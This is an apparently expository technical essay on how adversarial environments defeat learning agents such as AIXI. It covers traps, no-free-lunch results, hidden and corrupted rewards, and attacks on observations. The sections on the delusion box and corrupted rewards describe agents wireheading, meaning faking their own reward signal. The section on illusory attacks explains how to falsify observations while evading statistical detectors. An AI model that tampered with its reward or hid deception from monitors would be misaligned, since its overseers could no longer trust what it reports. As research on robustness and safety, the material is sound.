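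### Agents that randomise

The agent at the two buttons had an even chance of avoiding the trap on a single press if it tossed a fair coin. If the adversary can repeat the trap, the agent's chance of avoiding it every time shrinks quickly.

Suppose the agent chooses among $k$ actions in each of $n$ rounds. The adversary knows the probabilities but can't see how the dice will fall. In every round, it makes the likeliest action lead to hell and lets the agent carry on after any other. The likeliest of $k$ actions has probability at least $1/k$, so the agent escapes each round with probability at most $1 - 1/k$, whatever happened earlier. It has to escape all of them, so

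$$P(\text{escape}) \le \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}.$$

With two actions and ten rounds, the bound is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. An agent that chooses uniformly at random achieves exactly this, and an agent that favours one action in any round does worse. The environment contains no randomness, so a policy that takes a harmless action every time escapes with certainty, which makes the environment fair.

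When there are many actions, this adversary could trap the agent in fewer rounds. With ten actions, it takes 66 rounds to push the chance of escape below 1 in 1,000. It could instead make every action lead to hell except the least likely one, which has probability at most $1/k$. The chance of escaping for $n$ rounds is then at most $1/k^n$, so three rounds bring it down to 1 in 1,000. With two actions, the two methods are the same.

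Discounting doesn't help the agent much here, because most of the damage comes early. Suppose it gets reward 1 in each round it escapes and reward 0 forever after its first failure. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and no limit on the number of rounds, its expected value is at most

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{t\ge 1}(0.9 \times 0.5)^t = \frac{1}{11},$$

which is about 0.09. A policy that avoids every trap has value 1.

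### What the adversary has to know and remember

To trap a deterministic agent, the adversary only needs to know which action the agent takes after one particular history. If the agent randomises, the adversary needs to know which action is most likely (or least likely) after each history in which the agent has survived so far. When only the least likely action is safe, the agent can survive by only one sequence of actions, so over ten rounds the adversary needs to know the least likely action after ten histories. When the adversary punishes only the most likely of three actions, two actions are safe in each round, and over ten rounds it needs to know the most likely action after 1,023 histories.

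The environment can be simple. Its program has to store the replayed observations and about $\log_2 k$ bits for each action it singles out, plus a fixed overhead. The program needn't be longer for a more complicated agent, although what such an agent will do may be harder to work out.

The environment needs a permanent memory. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes a player who repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the resulting loss. The adversary fixes its rules in advance. It picks an action $y$ that the player takes first with some probability $p > 0$. The player loses nothing in the first round. In every later round, it loses 1 if its first action was $y$ and nothing otherwise. Over $T$ rounds the player loses about $pT$ on average, but it would have lost nothing by repeating any other action from the start.

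The usual measure of regret in this field is zero in this example. It counts what the player would have saved by switching its current action while the adversary kept reacting to the actions actually taken, and after round one no such switch makes any difference. Arora and colleagues therefore propose "policy regret", which compares the player's loss with what it would have lost if it had actually played the alternative from the beginning.

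They also prove that the player can do well if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ actions. The player repeats each action for a long block of rounds, so that the adversary forgets earlier actions, and judges the action by its average loss over the block. Policy regret then grows only in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. This method is useless against heaven and hell, because the effect of the first action is permanent.

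### Prediction and no free lunch

A trap only has to make the agent go wrong once. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows how to make any computable predictor wrong every time. The predictor guesses each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it, and Legg builds the sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last digit it saw, its sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every guess is wrong. The sequence is fair in the sense used here, because Legg shows that every computable sequence has some predictor that gets all of it right.

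Randomising its guesses helps a predictor, but the predictor still does not do significantly better than coin-flipping, because each digit of Legg's sequence is then whichever one it is less likely to guess.

The program that generates this sequence contains the predictor, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. Legg deduces that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least roughly $n$. But that complexity doesn't protect an agent from hell, because Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, however many it made first, and a single mistake can send an agent to hell.

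Leike and Hutter recall that the number of errors a predictor using a universal prior makes on any deterministic computable sequence is bounded by a multiple of the sequence's complexity. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes how to defeat such a predictor with the same trick of contradicting its predictions, but the resulting sequence is noncomputable. AIXI, which uses a universal mixture to choose actions, loses everything in a computable environment with only three states. It is more vulnerable because its first action determines everything that follows, whereas a predictor's guesses don't change the sequence.

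The best-known results of this kind are David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning and search algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over problems (Wolpert 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald 2021) gives a small example, in which somebody predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible runs of mornings, and 128 methods of predicting each morning from the ones before. Each method makes no mistakes in one run, one mistake in three runs, two mistakes in three runs and three mistakes in one run, so every method is wrong half the time on average. The run in which a method is always wrong is the first three digits of Legg's sequence.

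The equal averages depend on weighting all 8 runs equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, object that this weighting amounts to assuming that past mornings are no evidence about future ones, so it is unsurprising that nobody can learn. For optimisation, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for all algorithms to tie when every function in a finite set is equally likely: shuffling the values of any function in the set must always produce a function in the set. They report that practical problems are unlikely to form such a set.

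Wolpert, who doesn't recommend the uniform distribution either, uses it to show that an algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest. Anyone who prefers the algorithm is therefore assuming something about which problems will come up.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that is more relevant to an adversary, because it doesn't depend on averaging or weighting situations. For every learning algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In one textbook version, the failing algorithm has an expected error above one quarter and the other has none. This is close to Corollary 14, except that the algorithm makes ordinary mistakes instead of ending up in hell. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the statement is false for some artificial learning problems, where the possible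 situations are chosen to suit a particular method. Similarly, if an adversary can choose only from a short list of environments, an agent built for that list may be safe from traps.

### Unlucky, ignorant or unfaithful

Hutter's remark that one ill-informed mistake deserves little blame can be turned into an objection to everything above, namely that the trapped agent was faithful to its values throughout and just had bad luck or lacked information. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant asks how else someone should act if they know they are in either heaven or hell but not which. The reply is that they should follow their priors, as AIXI does.

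The objection succeeds if the question is whether AIXI violated its values in its own judgment. It did not, because it is a maximiser, so the trap produces only an outcome violation.

Calling the agent "unlucky" is less convincing, because bad luck would affect it only some of the time. A deterministic agent falls into the same trap every time because the failure follows from its policy, and if its designers change the habit that the trap exploits, the adversary can alter the trap to match. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent around people who have studied it should care about this, even if they would never call the agent unfaithful.

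Hutter also writes that an agent can't be blamed for failing at tasks no policy can solve. This doesn't excuse failure in a single heaven-and-hell environment, which some policies do solve, because half of all possible first actions lead to heaven.

An agent can fall into a trap and still meet a standard that doesn't count early mistakes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) calls an agent weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, it plays optimally on average in the limit. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet this standard by walking into traps. In hell every action earns 0, so every action is optimal and the agent never makes another mistake.

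The remaining explanation is ignorance. Warning the agent is not enough, because the adversary can account for a warning as it does for any other observation. It can begin the replay with a true message that one button is deadly and that the wiring depends on the agent's habits, work out what the policy does after that message, and wire the buttons accordingly. If the message named the deadly button, any maximiser that believed it and wanted the patients to live would avoid the trap. The adversary therefore has to keep the wiring hidden to catch a maximiser. If an agent believed a message naming the deadly button and pressed it anyway, ignorance would not explain its choice.

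## Hidden facts and false observations

An adversary that can hide the right facts needs only several environments that look the same to the agent but require different actions. It doesn't need to know the agent's habits.

### Environments that look alike

Suppose there are $k$ buttons and $k$ environments, $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_k$. In $\mu_i$, button $i$ delivers the medicine and every other button destroys it. The agent can look around for as long as it likes, but until it presses a button, all $k$ environments give it the same signals with the same probabilities. It can press only once, and if it never presses, the patients die.

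Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent presses button $i$. The policy responds only to the history, and each history before the press has the same probability in all $k$ environments, so $p_i$ is the same in all of them too. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the smallest, $p_j$, is at most $1/k$. Only button $j$ saves the patients in $\mu_j$, and therefore

$$P(\text{violation in } \mu_j) = 1 - p_j \ge 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

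Every policy has an environment in which it fails at least half the time with two buttons, and at least 90 per cent of the time with ten. These are outcome violations in a fair environment, since a policy that presses button $j$ saves everyone. The bound cannot be higher, because an agent that picks a button uniformly at random fails with probability exactly $1 - 1/k$ in each environment.

To choose $\mu_j$, the adversary has to know which button the agent is least likely to press. If it doesn't know, it can draw one of the $k$ environments at random, with equal probability. Every agent then fails with probability at least $1 - 1/k$, as on the first attempt in Hutter's example with $N$ outputs. Knowing the policy therefore doesn't help the adversary against an agent that randomises evenly. With ten buttons, it raises a deterministic agent's chance of failure from 90 to 100 per cent. The draw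 has to be even because an agent that knows one of the ten wirings comes up 30 per cent of the time can press the button that suits that wiring and fail only 70 per cent of the time.

If the agent gets a little information about which button is safe, the bound weakens only a little. With two buttons, let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of what the agent sees in the two environments, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The agent's probability of pressing left can differ by at most $\delta$ between the two environments, so its two failure probabilities add up to at least $1-\delta$, and the larger is at least $(1-\delta)/2$. Suppose a light shows the safe button correctly 60 per cent of the time. Then $\delta$ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.4, which the agent achieves by following the light. If the light gives a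 fresh, independent reading every minute, an agent that waits long enough can almost certainly find the safe button. To prevent this, the adversary has to force an early decision or cut off the light.

The bound also depends on each action being safe in only one environment. If every action is safe in at most $m$ of the $k$ environments, averaging over the environments shows that the agent fails with probability at least $1 - m/k$ in at least one of them. With ten environments and $m = 3$, that is 70 per cent. If the room also has a telephone, and a call to the pharmacist gets the medicine delivered under every wiring, then $m = k$ and the bound is zero. An agent that always telephones is then safe, but an adversary who chooses the environment might choose one without a telephone.

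### Rewards the agent never sees

An agent that destroys the medicine might find out afterwards, but if it never does, it can make the same mistake forever without falling into a trap. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) study this problem, called partial monitoring, in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*. The adversary secretly fixes a sequence of $n$ outcomes. In each round, the learner picks an action and receives some feedback, which need not reveal the action's loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

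Lattimore and Szepesvári's simplest example has two actions, two outcomes and feedback that is always the same. The learner loses 1 whenever its action doesn't match the outcome. If the adversary repeats one outcome for all $n$ rounds, the learner's expected losses for the two possible outcomes add up to $n$, so one of them is at least $n/2$. They call such games hopeless.

Lattimore and Szepesvári also describe a spam filter that can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". A wrong label incurs a loss of 1, while "don't know" incurs a loss of $c$ but reveals whether the message was spam. When $c$ is above one half, the best achievable worst-case regret over $n$ messages grows like $n^{2/3}$. When $c$ is positive but no more than one half, it grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, and when $c$ is zero, the filter can avoid regret by always answering "don't know". Ignoring constants, the regret over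 10,000 messages is about 460, 100 and 0 in these three cases. They prove that every finite game of this kind falls into one of four classes.

| Class | Worst-case regret | What the learner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | Nothing needed, as one action is always best |
| Easy | About $\sqrt n$ | Which of two rival actions is better, from those two and actions that lie between them |
| Hard | About $n^{2/3}$ | The same, but only by taking other actions that may be costly |
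| Hopeless | Proportional to $n$ | For some rivals, nothing that settles which is better |

*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) reports that the classification also holds for games with infinitely many outcomes, if losses and feedback depend linearly on some representation of the actions.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) gives a version with hidden states. There are two hypotheses about the environment. Under one, the agent should always take the first action, and under the other it should always take the second. All its actions are reversible, but no observation helps it tell which hypothesis is true. If the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, the two-button bound applies in every round, and under one of the hypotheses the agent misses at least half the reward forever.

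Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own expectation of it removes the regret, because at even odds each action then has a reward of one half. Kosoy points out that this keeps the agent's expected utility the same but changes the benchmark, because the ideal agent in the comparison is now also treated as not knowing which hypothesis is true.

Kosoy's remedy is to let rewards depend only on what an agent could observe by acting on the world. Kosoy proves that for every such reward, there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of it. Someone in Dominica can still value preventing malaria in Africa, because other people could check the result of a donation even if the donor never sees it. The restriction excludes caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no observable difference, which is the situation in Kosoy's hopeless example.

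The experiment may damage what the agent values. In one of Kosoy's examples, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to count them ruins them. The restriction also fits badly with some sensible values. A bodyguard robot that blocks a bullet with its own body may care whether the person survives, but if the bullet destroys the robot, it can't run an experiment to find out.

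Recent work on "monitored" decision processes treats access to the reward as part of the environment. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a small coin is closer than a large one, and the agent sees what coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they assume unknown rewards are as high as possible. An optimistic agent never presses the button, because both coins look equally good and the small one is nearer. The agent could still find out what the coins are worth, but the adversary has made checking unattractive to this kind of learner.

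*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem unsolvable if no policy is optimal for all the reward functions the agent can't tell apart, and hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of them. For unsolvable problems, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes that the agent assume the worst about every reward it can never observe. This is good advice if the agent has an alternative whose reward it can observe. In the two-button case, the agent can observe neither button's reward, so assuming the worst about both gives it no reason to prefer either.

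### Corrupted rewards

A reward signal may also be present but false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this by giving each state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$. The agent sees the state correctly, but the reward it observes is $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

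Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns worst-case regret, the largest amount of true reward that a policy can lose compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. If rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror image, a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1-r$ instead, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy earns 90 in the original and the worst earns 10. If our agent earns $x$ in the original, it earns $100 - x$ in the mirror image, where the best possible total is again 90. Its regrets are $90 - x$ and $x - 10$, which add up to 80, so at least one of them is at least 40,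 half of the largest possible loss. If the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, it may be in the world where the cake reward is false and the shower reward is real.

Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, because arbitrary corruption leaves no connection between observed and true rewards. Their second negative result is more troubling. Here the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt, and its environment has no traps, many high-reward states, and the option to stay in any state. Bayesian agents that maximise observed reward still do almost as badly as possible, and so do those that treat observed reward only as evidence about true reward.

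For example, an agent might face ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, where at most two of the states are corrupt. After exploring all ten, it settles in the one it considers best, say the one showing 1. But the readings would be the same if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 were really worth 1, in which case the agent loses 0.9 per step forever. With $n$ such states, the long-run loss is $1 - 1/n$ per step. (This resembles the bound for $k$ buttons because the rewards are scaled so that the lowest is $1/n$.) The cautious Bayesian and the naive one both fail because they cannot tell from their observations which readings are false. Choosing at random among states that look good can help when there are far more of them than corrupt states. If 100 states look good and two of them are corrupt, a random choice lands on a corrupt one only 2 per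 cent of the time.

Learning becomes possible again when the agent can get information about a state from somewhere else. An ordinary reward signal describes only the current state, so the agent has no other information about a corrupt state's value. A person's evaluation or a story can tell the agent about states it isn't in. Let $q$ be the largest possible number of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the observations are false, so the majority is right. The average regret of the Bayesian agent that cares about true reward then falls to zero.

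Fewer sources are enough if they happen to agree. In the paper's two-state example, at most one state is corrupt, and observations from both states indicate that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. This could be false only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can believe it. An ordinary learner that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only one of the four possibilities, the one in which the first is really worth 1 and the second 0.

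These results require that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and that the number of corrupt states has a known limit. An adversary who controls all of the agent's sources of information can make them agree on the same falsehood, and one who can set traps may destroy the agent before it has checked enough sources.

### The delusion box

The robot in the shower came across a false signal, whereas Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that can create its own. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent's action includes a small program, which the box runs on the true observation before passing the result to the agent. Initially, the box passes observations on unchanged.

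Ring and Orseau consider four agents modeled on AIXI, which differ in what they value and how they weight the future. They call their conclusions "statements", not theorems, and support them with "arguments".

The first agent maximises reward, which is part of its observations, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It does this at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

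The second agent's goal is defined by its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. The agent programs the box to display the goal as achieved. If this takes one step and actually achieving the goal takes five, the agent will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{1-5}$, or one in sixteen.

The third agent wants to predict its observations correctly. It uses the box to produce a sequence so simple that its predictions are never wrong, which cuts it off from the world. The fourth wants knowledge, which here means ruling out as many possible environments as it can. Observations it has written itself rule out very little, so Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently. Their argument covers only a version that already knows the true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

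Ring and Orseau regard the first three as failures because the agents no longer do what their designers wanted. It is less clear that the agents act against their own values. An agent that values a high number on its reward channel gets one from the box. But if we judge that agent by whether the patients live, it commits an outcome violation when it turns to the box and lets them die. An agent that values the patients' actual health has no use for a screen that shows them as well, provided it understands that the screen is false. The box is therefore dangerous mainly to agents with values about observations, and an adversary can exploit such values just by leaving a box within reach.

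Designers can respond by changing what the agent evaluates. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes design principles that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function or that function's inputs. It is also doubtful that trained systems resemble Ring and Orseau's first agent. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal, because reward shapes an agent's habits during training and need not become its goal. If that is right, the argument about the first agent applies to agents defined as reward maximisers, but not to every agent trained with rewards.

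Resisting an attacker's deception is also different from resisting self-deception. *The Hammer and the Nuke*, a personal web page, notes that an outside attacker distorts the reward to minimize the agent's total, while an agent that tampers with its own reward does so to maximize it. So a policy that holds up against the attacker may still use the box.

### An adversary who controls the sensors

The standard model of an outside attacker who falsifies what the agent sees is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In state $s$, the attacker shows the agent a state $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. For a navigation system, $B(s)$ might contain every position within ten metres of the true one. The agent acts on what it sees, with probabilities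 $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the environment responds from the true state $s$.

Without this limit, the adversary could show the agent the same observation in every state. The agent could not then tell the states apart, and the bound for environments that look alike would apply.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states and two actions. Without interference, the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. The adversary shows the first state as the second, and both the second and third as the first. An agent following that policy now takes the wrong action in every state and gets no reward, while an agent that acts at random still gets some. The environment is still fair, because a policy that takes action 1 when shown the first state and action 2 when shown the second would be right every time. If the adversary knew that the agent followed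 this new policy, it could make the agent choose wrongly in the first two states by showing them truthfully, if the rules allow that.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this fails when an adversary controls the observations, so an agent may need to randomise. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, because protecting the agent in one state can lower the value it gets in another.

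Their positive result limits the damage by how strongly the agent reacts to what it sees. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in any state the adversary may show instead. The agent then loses at most $\alpha D$ in any state, where

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 182, but the agent can't lose more than 10 in total. The bound is therefore informative only when $D$ is below about 0.055, that is, when a false observation can shift the agent's choice by no more than about 5.5 percentage points. A constant agent has $D = 0$ and loses nothing to false observations, but only because it acts the same way whatever it observes.

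Tampering with an agent's camera can make the agent break a rule against pressing buttons that are red, but not a rule against pressing buttons it sees as red.

Training against such attacks has proved difficult. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier adversarial training on the video game Pong raised an agent's score under attack from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to +21. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one reason. False observations compound, because each wrong action leads to a new state in which the agent can be wrong again. The attacks used in training must be strong enough to make the agent robust, but not so strong that the task becomes effectively unsolvable and the agent learns nothing.

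*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a result that a policy with the best expected return under attack can be found when the probabilities of the starting states are known. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' negative result, because those probabilities determine how much each starting state counts. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) belongs to a line of work that seeks guarantees instead of good test scores. These guarantees give a minimum performance only if the adversary stays within the perturbations they cover. Like most related research, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) assumes that each false observation stays within a small fixed distance of the truth.

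### Lies an agent could detect

A small distance from the truth doesn't make a lie hard to detect, and a large one doesn't make it easy. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, measure instead how far the lies change the statistics of what the agent observes. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over the agent's histories when nobody interferes, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attack $\nu$. An $\varepsilon$-illusory attack does as much damage as possible while keeping

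$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \varepsilon.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case, no statistical test on the agent's history can detect an adversary, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call the attack a perfect illusion.

The example lasts one step. The environment starts in state 1 with probability one third and in state 2 with probability two thirds, and the agent sees the state and chooses between two actions. An agent that trusts its observations has an expected reward of 1. An adversary that always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then sees state 1 two thirds of the time instead of one third. Over 30 rounds, it would expect to see state 1 about 10 times but would see it about 20 times, a gap of nearly four standard deviations.

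A subtler adversary always lies when the true state is 1 and lies half the time when it is 2. The agent then sees state 1 one third of the time, as it would if the observations were accurate, and its expected reward is 1/6. Hiding the lies this way reduces the damage by a sixth.

These figures fit a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2, and 0 for a wrong action in either state. We can use those rewards to work out how other policies would do.

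| Policy | Honest sensors | Perfect illusion | Constant lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Assume the opposite | 0 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Always act as if in state 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each column has a policy that does much better than the worst one, but the agent can't tell the first two columns apart. If a coin flip decided between honest sensors and the perfect illusion, no policy could average more than 2/3, so no policy can guarantee more than 2/3 in both. An agent can guarantee 2/3 by ignoring what it sees, but it then gives up a third of its reward when the sensors are honest.

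In experiments on standard reinforcement learning tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that automated detectors were much worse at detecting illusory attacks than earlier kinds. A small study suggested that people also find them harder to detect. The researchers conclude that software defences may not be enough and that designers may also have to protect the sensors.

Even a detectable lie can succeed if the agent must act after too few observations. The adversary who always lies in the one-step example is easy to catch over 30 rounds, but if the first wrong action is fatal, the agent gets no more observations. A statistical test also needs a standard for honest observations, and an adversary who controls the environment from the first step doesn't have to provide one. A thermometer that has always read ten degrees too high looks normal unless the agent can observe something else that contradicts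 it.

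## AIXI's prior and the limits of exploration

An agent can mistrust a thermometer only if it expects a different reading, and what it expects before its first observation depends on its prior. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language (formally, a universal Turing machine) used to measure program lengths. Leike and Hutter show that some languages make AIXI keep following a bad policy because it expects to be punished for deviating, even though no such punishment exists.

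### The dogmatic prior

Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. As soon as the agent takes any other action, $\nu$ gives reward 0, and it goes on giving 0 forever. They then mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

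The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal mixture allows. Because $\xi$ is part of the mixture, $\xi'$ still gives every computable environment some weight, so an agent that maximises reward under $\xi'$ is an AIXI agent. By Theorem 7, if this agent has followed $\pi$ so far, and the expected future value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is more than $\varepsilon$, then its only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes.

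The proof is short. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so $\nu$ has a share of 0.990 and $\xi$ has 0.0099. While the agent follows $\pi$, both give the same probability to everything it sees, and Bayes's rule leaves these shares unchanged, whether the agent has taken one step or a million. If the agent departs from $\pi$, then with probability 0.990 it never gets another reward. Otherwise it gets at most 1 per step, so departing is worth at most 0.0099. Staying is worth the same under $\nu$ as under $\xi$, which is more than 0.01. AIXI therefore stays. (The same argument works for every $\varepsilon$, because departing is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.)

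Suppose the policy $\pi$ pulls a lever that gives a reward of 0.02 at every step, and the next lever gives a reward of 1. As long as $\xi$ predicts the 0.02 correctly, AIXI will never pull the better lever.

In an online discussion of the theorem, somebody proposed an AIXI that only prints "I am stupid", because under its prior, printing anything else would very probably lead to hell. Its operators could try to stop this by withholding all reward until it expects almost none in the future. But if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, an occasional stray reward, say from a cosmic ray striking the hardware, might keep the reward it expects above the threshold.

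The prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$ almost perfectly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 99 per cent of the discount weight falls on the first 44 steps, and the agent can see only finitely many histories in that time. Leike and Hutter choose a threshold below $\pi$'s value under $\xi$ after each of those histories. AIXI then copies $\pi$ for 44 steps, and its value is within 0.01 of $\pi$'s in every environment, even a noncomputable one (Corollary 8). If only finitely many steps carry discount weight, the imitation is exact, and for every deterministic policy there is a prior that makes it the only policy AIXI will choose (Corollary 9).

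So AIXI can also imitate a policy that does nearly as badly as possible. By Corollary 13, for any universal mixture used to score agents, some AIXI with a different prior has an average score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The mixture can also be chosen so that doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

Leike and Hutter also give an example in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a sequence. If $\pi$ gets every third digit right, AIXI with a prior dogmatic about $\pi$ also gets a third of them right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward predicts well with any of these priors, because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect it.

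### The indifference prior

A different prior can make AIXI indifferent between its actions. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter use a language in which every program begins with $m$ extra bits. A 0 in position $t$ leaves the agent's action at step $t$ unchanged, and a 1 swaps it for the other action before the rest of the program receives it.

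The prior gives every string of extra digits the same weight. With $m = 3$ there are eight strings, and whatever three actions the agent chooses, each of the eight possible sequences of actions reaches the rest of the program with weight one eighth. The agent therefore expects to see the same things whatever it chooses. Learning doesn't help either, because the agent can't use the discovery that step 1 was swapped to predict whether step 2 will be. Every policy is optimal under this prior (Theorem 6), and what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

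An agent with this prior rates the two buttons equally, even if a light shows which one is safe. A tie-breaking rule unrelated to the agent's values then decides whether the patients live. The trick fails if the agent lives longer than the $m$ steps the language allows for, since its later actions reach the program unchanged.

### Why the language matters

The choice of programming language matters little for predicting a sequence, because switching languages changes the length of any shortest program by at most a constant number of bits, and so changes the bound on prediction errors by at most a constant. A predictor sees the true next digit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior.

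We could try to exclude bad languages by requiring short translations to and from some reference language. Leike and Hutter calculate that running reference-language programs on the indifferent machine takes $m$ extra bits, which is a million if the agent cares about a million steps. A limit on translation length therefore excludes that prior for any long-lived agent. The dogmatic machine needs only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Translating the other way takes about as many bits as describing the reference language, the policy and $\varepsilon$. A limit that allows 7 bits will therefore allow many dogmas with simple policies, and somebody still has to choose the reference language.

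Leike adds a prior that disables AIXI*tl*, Hutter's cut-down version of AIXI. AIXI*tl* runs a program only after proving that the program never overstates the reward it will obtain. In Leike's language, the interpreter first spends some steps looking for a contradiction in formal arithmetic, and if it finds one, it outputs a reward estimate higher than any possible reward. If arithmetic is consistent, the interpreter never finds a contradiction, and the language works exactly like the one it is based on, with programs needing no extra bits. But Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore can't prove that any program never overstates its reward, so it has no programs to run and takes no action.

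Markus Müller tried to identify natural programming languages by how easily other languages can simulate them, but the probability distribution over languages that he was looking for does not exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that, without an agreed way to choose a language, AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

### Has the environment done anything?

The question is about attacks by the environment, but a dogmatic prior is an attack on the agent. Theorem 7 uses such a prior to change what AIXI believes, so it shows nothing about an AIXI with a sensible prior. Corollary 14, the heaven-and-hell proof, leaves AIXI as it is and chooses an environment based on the agent.

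The theorem does answer the related question of how many environments can defeat a given agent. An AIXI with an ordinary prior fails in environments designed around its habits. The AIXI at the lever commits an outcome violation in any environment where another lever is safe to pull and gives more reward, and someone could build such an environment without knowing anything about the agent. Given its beliefs, the agent still never violates its values, because it believes that the other lever leads to hell.

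A designer might want a dogmatic prior. If $\pi$ never presses red buttons, AIXI will avoid them too, because the prior makes it expect very little reward for deviating from $\pi$. This is a weaker safeguard than a rule against pressing red buttons, because the guarantee ends when $\pi$'s expected future reward falls to $\varepsilon$ or below. An adversary can cause this by withholding reward from everything except red buttons. An agent that followed the rule would forgo the reward and still not press them.

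### Can experience teach a dogma?

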